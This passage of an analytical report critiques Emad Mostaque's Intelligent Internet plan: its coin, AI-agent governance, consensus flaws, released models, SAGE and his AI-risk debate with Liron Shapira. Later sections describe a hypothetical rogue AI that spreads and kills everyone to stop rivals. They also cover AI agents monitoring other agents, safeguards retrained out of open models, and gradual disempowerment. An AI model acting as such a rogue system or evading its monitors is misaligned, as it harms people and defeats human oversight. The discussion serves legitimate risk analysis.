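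The version he described on Moonshots would do more for someone who has lost their job, because they can't pay rent with free AI. But the reserve rule would make it expensive. A country of 50 million people that gave everyone credits worth $10 a day would issue $182.5 billion in credits a year. If it had to hold 10% of their value in Foundation Coins, it would need another $18 billion of coins every year, unless fees or taxes took old credits out of circulation.

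The Treasury would receive a share of every block reward and of the fees on the global ledger. It would destroy some of those coins to limit the supply and give the rest as grants for public datasets, model training, infrastructure and open-source tools. The founding Champions would control this money at first.

### Government by AI agents

Under Mostaque's plan, two groups of AI agents would supervise the network. In the first, the Guardian Lattice, Sentinels recheck receipts and monitor the Champions, Advisers write risk reports for people to read, and Implementers can halt the network in an emergency. The second, the Oracle Council, would decide what work counts as beneficial and what score a receipt needs. Each of its fifteen members is an AI agent with a small team of other agents that run simulations and check licences. A change passes with ten votes, human overseers sign it, and it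 takes effect after thirty days.

New Guardian agents take over every six months after an election weighted by stake. Since the Champions hold the stake, they would in effect choose their own inspectors. A majority of Sentinels must also approve each new Champion, so the founding twelve could keep rivals out. Mostaque's safeguard is that the agents' code is public and anyone can rerun their checks. That could expose a biased Sentinel, but ordinary citizens could not vote to remove it. They could only copy the software and start another network.

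Fifteen AI votes may also amount to far fewer independent opinions. If every Council agent ran on the same model, one hidden flaw could affect all their votes. Mostaque raised a similar worry on Moonshots, that an attack could turn many AI systems harmful at once because they were trained on such similar data. He argued that a more diverse range of models would be more resistant. The whitepaper does not require the Council's agents to use different models.

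### Can anyone measure benefit?

At one block every 4.3 minutes, the network would accept about 335 receipts a day, or 28 from each of the twelve Champions. If Brazilians asked their Champion 500 million questions a day, each receipt would have to cover about 18 million questions. But a receipt only has to pass its threshold, and Mostaque sets no minimum amount of work, so the Champion could earn just as much by submitting 28 receipts that each covered one well-answered question.

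A fixed reward has the advantage of giving Champions no reason to inflate a score that already passes, but it also gives them no reason to help more people. Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that the more chips a Champion installed, the more coins it would mine. That cannot be true if Champions take equal turns and every block pays the same.

Citizens' free AI would therefore depend on the Champions' duty to serve the daily quota, since the coin does not secure it. The whitepaper says a Champion loses its licence for signing conflicting blocks, missing too many votes or submitting substandard receipts, but does not list failing to provide the free AI. Mostaque evidently intends some penalty for this, as he said on Moonshots that operators who cut people off would not get the money.

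His answer to fraud is more developed. Any validator can dispute a receipt, and the Champion must then hand over the files so that Sentinels can rerun the evaluation. If they confirm fraud, the Champion loses part of its stake and the network destroys the reward. This should catch a Champion that invents its outputs, but it would do much less to stop one from doing real work that nobody needs. For example, a Champion could have its own agents ask millions of medical questions and answer every one correctly. The rules for coordinating agents require a project to have at least three parts, so an operator could split a simple job into three.

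*Designing the Dual Currency*, an unofficial proposal for a local trial of the book's two currencies, acknowledges that somebody has to define "useful computation" and that doing so brings back the political disputes the coin was supposed to avoid.

Private work is even harder to check. The woman in Recife would not want foreign operators to read her medical question, but validators need samples of inputs and outputs to verify a receipt. Under Mostaque's plan, her agent can mark the work as private, so only a scrambled fingerprint reaches the ledger. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed a file, but not whether the advice in it was good. Mostaque writes that Guardians would test private data without exposing it, but does not explain how.

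### Four Champions out of twelve

If the twelve Champions have equal stakes, eight signatures make a block final. Four dishonest Champions could send one block to four of the eight honest ones and a conflicting block to the other four, then sign both. Each block would have eight signatures, so the dishonest Champions could spend the same coins twice.

Mostaque is inconsistent about this case. In one chapter he assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake behaves correctly, which is true when eight of the twelve are honest. In another he says the system is safe as long as less than a third colludes, which rules out four dishonest Champions. Requiring nine signatures would fix the problem, because any two groups of nine share at least six members, and at least two of those six would be honest. However, four Champions could then stop the network by going offline, instead of the five needed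 under the eight-signature rule.

He also relies on the safety proofs of HotStuff, a published method for reaching agreement by vote. HotStuff uses several rounds of voting and his design uses one, so he would need to show that the proofs still apply.

Mostaque's deterrent is to take away the licence and part of the stake of any Champion caught signing two conflicting blocks. The signatures are good evidence, so the rule would be easy to enforce afterwards. But four is a small number if governments can pressure their national operators. Mostaque told Moonshots that he was aiming for a "credibly neutral" network and that people who want full decentralisation can use Bitcoin.

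How well the penalty deters anyone depends on its size, which is one of several values Mostaque has yet to set:

- the stake each Champion must deposit and the share it loses for misconduct
- the number of missed votes that costs a Champion its licence
- the number of validators that must sample the files behind a receipt
- how long a departing Champion must wait to get its stake back
- the reserve of Foundation Coins behind each Culture Credit
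- the Treasury's share of each block reward, and how much of its income it destroys

Nobody can yet work out whether honesty would pay, because the undecided numbers determine what cheating costs and who gets the money. A design can reasonably leave some other numbers until after testing.

### One account per person, without an identity check

Mostaque wants each person to have exactly one account, but he also wants the basic account to require no proof of identity. A computer can generate thousands of keys in seconds, and the ledger does not show whether they belong to thousands of people or to one. For the same reason, a Champion cannot tell whether an account holder lives in its country.

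Mostaque would keep fake accounts at the lowest allowance unless their owner proves personhood or contributes computing power. But someone with a thousand fake accounts would still get a thousand free allowances. He writes that the cost of stake and computing deters this, although account holders do not deposit any stake. A fee for registering a key would help, and transactions on the global ledger do carry fees in Foundation Coins. Mostaque does not say whether new users would have to pay a fee, and charging them would exclude some of the people he most wants to reach.

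This may be tolerable for free AI, since websites already limit free-trial abuse only imperfectly. It would be much more serious if Culture Credits became a payment for being human, because someone could then collect an income for every fake person they created. The network would probably have to require proof of personhood for the payments, even if the AI stayed open to everyone.

### What a coin buys and where the money goes

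Mostaque describes each coin as "collateralized" by useful computing. Collateral normally means something a creditor can claim if a debt goes unpaid. Once a Champion has answered a question, the computing is finished and the coin's holder has no claim on it. When Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked how a buyer could redeem a coin, Mostaque did not name anything the buyer could redeem it for, but replied that people would trust and value a currency whose sale had helped others.

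The coin could still have a price, because users would need it for fees, Champions for their stakes and countries for their reserves. But that demand depends on people using the network. Anyone buying the coin for another reason would be relying on somebody else to want it later, as with Bitcoin. Proof-of-Benefit would show how a coin was created, but wouldn't give it a minimum value.

The unofficial trial in *Designing the Dual Currency* is more cautious. Its Foundation Coin would be a voucher, with no blockchain, that people buy with ordinary money and can exchange back for a 3% fee. The model is the Chiemgauer, a euro-backed Bavarian currency. It has circulated since 2003, which shows that redeemable money can last, but it still has only about 3,000 consumers. Such a voucher would not raise new money for computers, because the issuer has to keep the euros in reserve.

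Mostaque told Moonshots and The Cognitive Revolution that all the proceeds of coin sales would go to computing for good causes, such as supercomputers that organise the world's knowledge of cancer. Buyers could choose the cause.

The whitepaper has no such rule. Champions receive the coins they mine, except for a Treasury share that is still undecided, and may use the proceeds as they like. Treasury grants could support cancer research, but it is not among their listed purposes. The promise also could not cover later trades, because the buyer of a second-hand coin pays its previous owner. If all the money from first sales went to cancer research, Champions would need another way to fund free AI, unless the same computers ran the research and provided the AI.

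Mostaque also said on Moonshots that his company had been mining since January. This is hard to reconcile with the whitepaper, in which no coin exists until Champions accept a receipt. Own Your Mind found neither a ledger nor a coin in 2026.

### What citizens would own

In the Master Plan, Mostaque promises "agents you own, on a network that belongs to you." The first half is fairly accurate. The woman in Recife would control her keys, her copy of the agent and the personal information on her phone. No company could delete the agent, and she could switch it to another model. But she would still depend on somebody else's computers for questions too hard for her phone.

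The whitepaper gives much less support for the second half. Champions are franchises that applicants win through their stake and technical readiness, and an ordinary company could run one for profit. Citizens get no shares in the Champions, no coins for simply using the service and no vote on the rules.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Mostaque described a more generous plan. He would value each Champion at a dollar and give all its equity to the country's citizens. On Moonshots, he included local institutions among the owners. If this became a binding rule, citizens would own the computers and the coins those computers earned. He would still have to explain who would buy the first machines and deposit the stake without receiving any shares. Citizens would also need voting rights, and perhaps a ban on selling their shares, because many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the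 1990s and a few investors ended up with the companies.

Other proposals would give citizens a share of AI's income and leave the technology with companies. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman favours either "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds in which citizens hold a stake. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. Such a fund is easier to set up than a new currency, but it would not give citizens control over the AI that teaches their children.

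Mostaque thinks shares in AI companies would pay too little. He told The Cognitive Revolution that even if OpenAI were worth $100 trillion and Americans owned a tenth of it, each would have $29,000 in shares and a dividend of about $1,500 a year. His own coin would give each person less. If all Foundation Coins were worth $2 trillion, the figure he gives for Bitcoin, and the network divided them equally among eight billion people, each person would get a one-time allocation worth $250. Any lasting income would have to come from Culture Credits, which he has not finished designing.

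## What has been built, how it was received, and whether wide distribution is safer

Mostaque's original strategy for reaching Human Symbiosis was to start small. He bases his account of social change on freezing, which begins at one point in a liquid and spreads. In *The Three Futures*, he therefore calls for "Symbiotic Zones", cities, companies or online networks that adopt his whole model. He hopes they will become so prosperous that others copy them, much as the Renaissance spread from Florence.

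A small trial costs little, and if it fails, few people suffer. But copying a successful trial takes time. The Renaissance took more than a century to spread across Europe, and Mostaque allows about three years. A zone's success could also be misleading, because a city offering free AI might prosper just by attracting ambitious people from elsewhere.

By May 2026 Mostaque had changed his mind. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), an interview on the podcast Brainpower, he said that every country now wanted its own AI. (P(Doom) is his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He therefore plans to create "state champions" country by country, as a new version of the whitepaper's National Champions. Each would still start with a valuation of one dollar, then sell shares to locals, then to multinationals, and finally list on a stock exchange. This plan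 is hard to reconcile with the full local ownership he promised in the same interview.

In July Mostaque was considering giving 1% of a British champion's equity each year to the children born in the country, according to a podcast summary by Prometheus Root. Britain has roughly 650,000 births a year, so the champion would have to be worth £65 billion for each child's share to be worth £1,000.

### Software without a network

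According to Own Your Mind, Intelligent Internet has released nine models and twenty datasets, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The code for its main tools has the same licence. The scores below are the company's own, taken from its blog and published model descriptions.

| Software | What it does | Releases | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical | Answers health questions | Updated July 2025 | 70.5% average on ten medical tests; 46.8% on HealthBench for a later version |
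| II-Search-4B | Looks up facts | Summer 2025 | 91.8% on SimpleQA |
| II-Commons | Searches scientific papers | Second version July 2025, web version December 2025 | None given |
| Common Ground | Coordinates teams of agents | July 2025, new core by April 2026 | None given |
| II-Agent | Writes software, does research | Open beta October 2025, version 1 by April 2026 | 61.8% on Terminal Bench 2; 45.1% on SWE-Bench Pro |

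The II-Search score is the most informative because it comes with a baseline. The team started from a Qwen model that scored 76.8% on the same short factual questions, so further training added 15 points. II-Medical comes closest to what the Master Plan promised, since people can run it at home whatever happens to the company.

Mostaque has made bigger claims for his medical work. In about April 2026, he said in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, an interview with Liron Shapira on the Doom Debates podcast, that a small model his team trained the previous summer had outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors. If he meant II-Medical, its HealthBench score does not support the claim. OpenAI, which created that test of health conversations, reported a score of 60% for its o3 model in May 2025, before GPT-5 existed.

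II-Agent scored higher on Terminal Bench 2, a test of command-line work, than the 58.0% that Own Your Mind gives for Anthropic's Claude Code. But an agent gets much of its ability from the model it calls. The hosted version of II-Agent launched its chat feature with Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and the hosted II-Commons runs on Gemini 3. Anyone using these websites still relies on the companies whose power Mostaque wants to reduce.

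A technically able person can run II-Agent at home with an open-weight model. For everyone else, the software makes it easier to switch suppliers, which is useful but leaves them far from independent. Mostaque seems to accept this. He told Shapira that the champions should be among the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this might influence how those companies behave.

The ledger and coin, the first step of the Master Plan, have not launched yet. Own Your Mind found no timetable even for a test network, and no post on Intelligent Internet's blog by May 2026 announced one. Someone has issued an unofficial token under the ticker "II", which Own Your Mind warns readers not to buy.

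Mostaque told Shapira he didn't know whether the currency would arrive in time and that getting AI to people mattered more. That priority is sensible, but the currency was supposed to pay for the computers. Without it, the champions need funding from investors or governments, which may explain the planned share sales.

### SAGE and the postponed summit

SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is Mostaque's attempt to put AI agents into government. The FII Institute (2025), the foundation behind the Future Investment Initiative conference in Riyadh, announced it on 28 October 2025. Officials would use SAGE to simulate the social and economic effects of a policy before adopting that policy, and local developers could add tools for schools, hospitals or energy. The institute promised a first trial version at the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November and a full public launch at its tenth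 conference in 2026.

That conference did not take place in 2026. The organisers postponed it after Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, according to Essaid's *Saudi Arabia sets October 2027 date for next iteration of flagship FII* (2026). It is now scheduled for 25 to 28 October 2027 (Xinhua, *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027*, 2026).

Mostaque had given Shapira a separate timetable, under which a few dozen institutions would get SAGE around June 2026 and everyone could download it in September. No public release had surfaced by early December, though some institutions may have private access. He also said dozens of nations were lined up, but didn't name any.

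A release would not settle whether the simulations are any good. The obvious test is to give SAGE the details of past policies, withhold the outcomes, and compare its forecasts with them. The institute's announcement gave no accuracy figures.

### From economics to physics

In spring 2026 Intelligent Internet introduced Logos, which it calls a "first-principles augmented intelligence system", and began publishing physics papers. The first, *One Postulate*, is about special relativity. Einstein built that theory in 1905 on two assumptions: that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. Mostaque told Brainpower that the first assumption is enough, because the algebra requires the speed of light to be positive, and that people had missed this for 121 years.

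Physicists have studied this question since 1910, when Vladimir Ignatowski tried to derive relativity without the assumption about light. With some standard assumptions about symmetry, the first principle leaves two sensible possibilities, either a top speed that everyone agrees on or no top speed. Newton's mechanics has no top speed and still satisfies the principle. A proof that rules Newton out must therefore assume something more, and the paper's value depends on whether that extra assumption is more convincing than Einstein's.

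*The Cosmological Constant Is Positive* has a similar problem. A positive constant makes the expansion of space speed up. Einstein's equations have consistent solutions whether the constant is positive, zero or negative, and physicists prefer a positive one because astronomers observed in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating.

As with the book, Mostaque encourages readers to check the papers with AI. But when chatbots rate his cosmology paper five out of ten, he points out that they give Einstein's general relativity the same score and concludes that unfamiliar ideas confuse them. If he dismisses their criticism this way, their approval shouldn't count for much either.

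Mostaque's *Common Wealth* (2026) returns to society in four papers on personhood, economics, law and the state. The economics paper says that people choose by comparing an option's value with their community's shared expectations, which he calls *doxa*. His description matches a formula that economists and AI researchers already use:

chance of choosing an option ∝ community's expectation × e^(value ÷ τ)

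Here τ is the price of information. Suppose a community expects 90% of school leavers to take the local job and 10% to move away, and moving is worth two units more than staying. Then 12% move when τ is 10, and 86% move when τ is 0.5. Mostaque concludes that as intelligence gets cheaper, shared expectations become the last scarce resource.

The formula is a plausible account of custom, but it doesn't show that citizens should own AI or that an economy needs a new currency. Mostaque does not list MIND, the book's replacement for GDP, among the paper's key concepts.

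### The audience for the book

Podcasts have given Mostaque his most visible audience. He returned to The Cognitive Revolution to discuss the book, was interviewed about it on The Tea with Myriam François in November 2025, and appeared a month later on The Brave Marketer (2025), a podcast from the browser company Brave. Shapira introduced him as an Amazon best-selling author.

Mostaque's most prominent ally is Peter Diamandis, who hosts Moonshots, sits on the FII Institute's board and announced SAGE with him. Because the same friendship connects the podcast, the conference and the product, they are weaker evidence of wide backing than three separate endorsements would be.

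Shapira tested the book's claims about safety in an interview, while Bardi's review dealt with its physics. Shapira, who campaigns to warn the public that AI could soon cause human extinction, shares most of Mostaque's expectations. Both predicted that American unemployment, 4.4% in February 2026, would reach at least 6.4% by April 2028. The deadline falls a month before the thousand days end, which makes this one of the easiest of Mostaque's forecasts to check. Shapira had already lost $200 on a similar bet from 2023.

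### Shapira's challenge

Mostaque puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. In his main scenario, a capable AI spreads and decides to kill everyone because people might build a rival to it. He told Shapira it was hard to see the chance falling below 30% or 40% even if the whole world adopted his plan.

By his own estimate, then, complete success would lower the risk by 10 to 20 percentage points. If there is a one in ten chance that the world adopts the plan, the expected reduction is only one or two points. That would still matter a great deal if the estimates were right, but most of the risk would remain.

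Shapira asked how the plan would stop a superintelligent AI that one bad command could turn against people. He compared such an AI to a rocket powered by nuclear explosions, which flies well until something leaks. Mostaque replied that disrupting Bitcoin takes roughly as much computing power as the whole Bitcoin network has. Similarly, he argued, a rogue AI would have to overcome a worldwide network of civic agents to do lasting damage.

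The comparison with Bitcoin doesn't work, because Bitcoin's computing power protects the order of entries in its ledger, while a rogue AI could attack a power grid or release a virus without touching any ledger. Mostaque's own ledger would also lack that protection, because its validators vote with their stakes. He had also told Shapira that superintelligence would need no more computing than the world already has, and that AIs would eventually beat any group of humans "to a vast degree". If he is right, a large network of people and weaker agents would be a poor defence.

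Shapira then compared the plan to Elon Musk's answer to the danger, which is to build another AI. Mostaque conceded that his own AI could also go rogue, but thought openness made this less likely. He said he was building "satisficing" AI, which does a limited job well enough and doesn't try to maximise anything. That could make an individual agent safer, but it would not restrain agents built by other people.

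Shapira also raised the idea of a treaty that would let governments pause AI development. Mostaque thought one would be valuable but repeated his view from 2024 that it was probably too late for one. His own plan also needs rival countries to cooperate, but one country can begin alone and get something useful from it.

### Losing control gradually

Mostaque's plan may work better against a slower danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Like Drago and Laine, they expect institutions to serve people less once those institutions no longer need them, and they add that the losses can reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers might lobby for laws that favour machines, which would weaken people's position further. This can happen without anyone intending it, because anyone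 who holds back loses out to competitors.

A free agent would help people cope, but it wouldn't make governments need them again. It could also speed up the loss of control. Mostaque told Brainpower that the AI closest to a person will have the most influence over them. Someone who lets an agent choose their news and vote has given up much of what Mostaque wants to protect. Voting shares in a champion would do more, because they'd give citizens an income and some power that don't depend on their work.

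SAGE, Mostaque's policy engine, fits poorly with this concern. In *The Last Court*, the law paper in *Common Wealth*, he warns that machines could improve law by every measure while concentrating power. He proposes asking whether a change spreads force among independent hands or gathers it together. Yet he told Shapira that he wants every government to use SAGE, so that it becomes a Schelling point that they coordinate around. In the same interview, he used "Schelling point" to describe a danger, in which an untrustworthy AI steers public debate by publishing scores for policies or for a defendant's guilt.

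Open code would let governments inspect and adapt SAGE. But a single engine for every government carries the same risk as an Oracle Council whose agents all run on one model.

### Open weights or a duopoly

The main argument against releasing powerful models is that people will misuse them, because developers cannot recall the copies and criminals can retrain them to remove the safeguards. This has already happened with Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using open image models to make child sexual abuse imagery on their own computers, where no company could see it.

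More capable models could do more damage. Shapira thinks there is a significant chance that a skilled hacker, working for a year with the models of spring 2026, could build a system that makes viruses and persuades millions of people to join a movement. Mostaque himself supports part of this argument when he calls dangerous AI a file that anyone can copy, while a nuclear weapon needs a whole supply chain.

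Mostaque doubts that closed models are much safer than open ones. He told Shapira that the labs' security is so bad that everyone should assume North Korea, China and Russia already have the best weights. Even if he is right, releasing the weights openly would be more dangerous, because criminals could get them too.

His stronger argument is about who controls access to AI. In the July interview that Prometheus Root published, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a near-duopoly on the most capable models. He also said that Anthropic's Fable had just returned after 18 days offline at the US government's behest. He fears that companies will cut off people whose views they dislike, or that governments will license access and demand proof of patriotism.

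The Fable shutdown supports both sides. People who depended on the model lost access to it overnight, which would not have happened if they had had the weights on their own machines. But if Fable had been helping terrorists, being able to shut it down would have saved lives.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Keeping a model closed therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. The delay is valuable if defenders use it. For example, a software company could use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before criminals get an equally good one. Defending against a new virus is harder, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine could take longer than the delay. Mostaque said in July that only a good AI can stop a bad one, which is more convincing for software than for pandemics.

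The gap also limits how much open weights can reduce concentration. A citizen's free model would usually be weaker than the companies' own, and each new version would depend on Chinese developers continuing to give their work away. If they stopped, people would keep the old models but fall further behind.

Countries could spread the ownership of AI without releasing every model's weights. Citizens could hold voting shares in a champion that runs closed models for them, and developers could release the weights once defenders had prepared. But whoever decided when each model was safe to release would hold some of the power that Mostaque wants to disperse.
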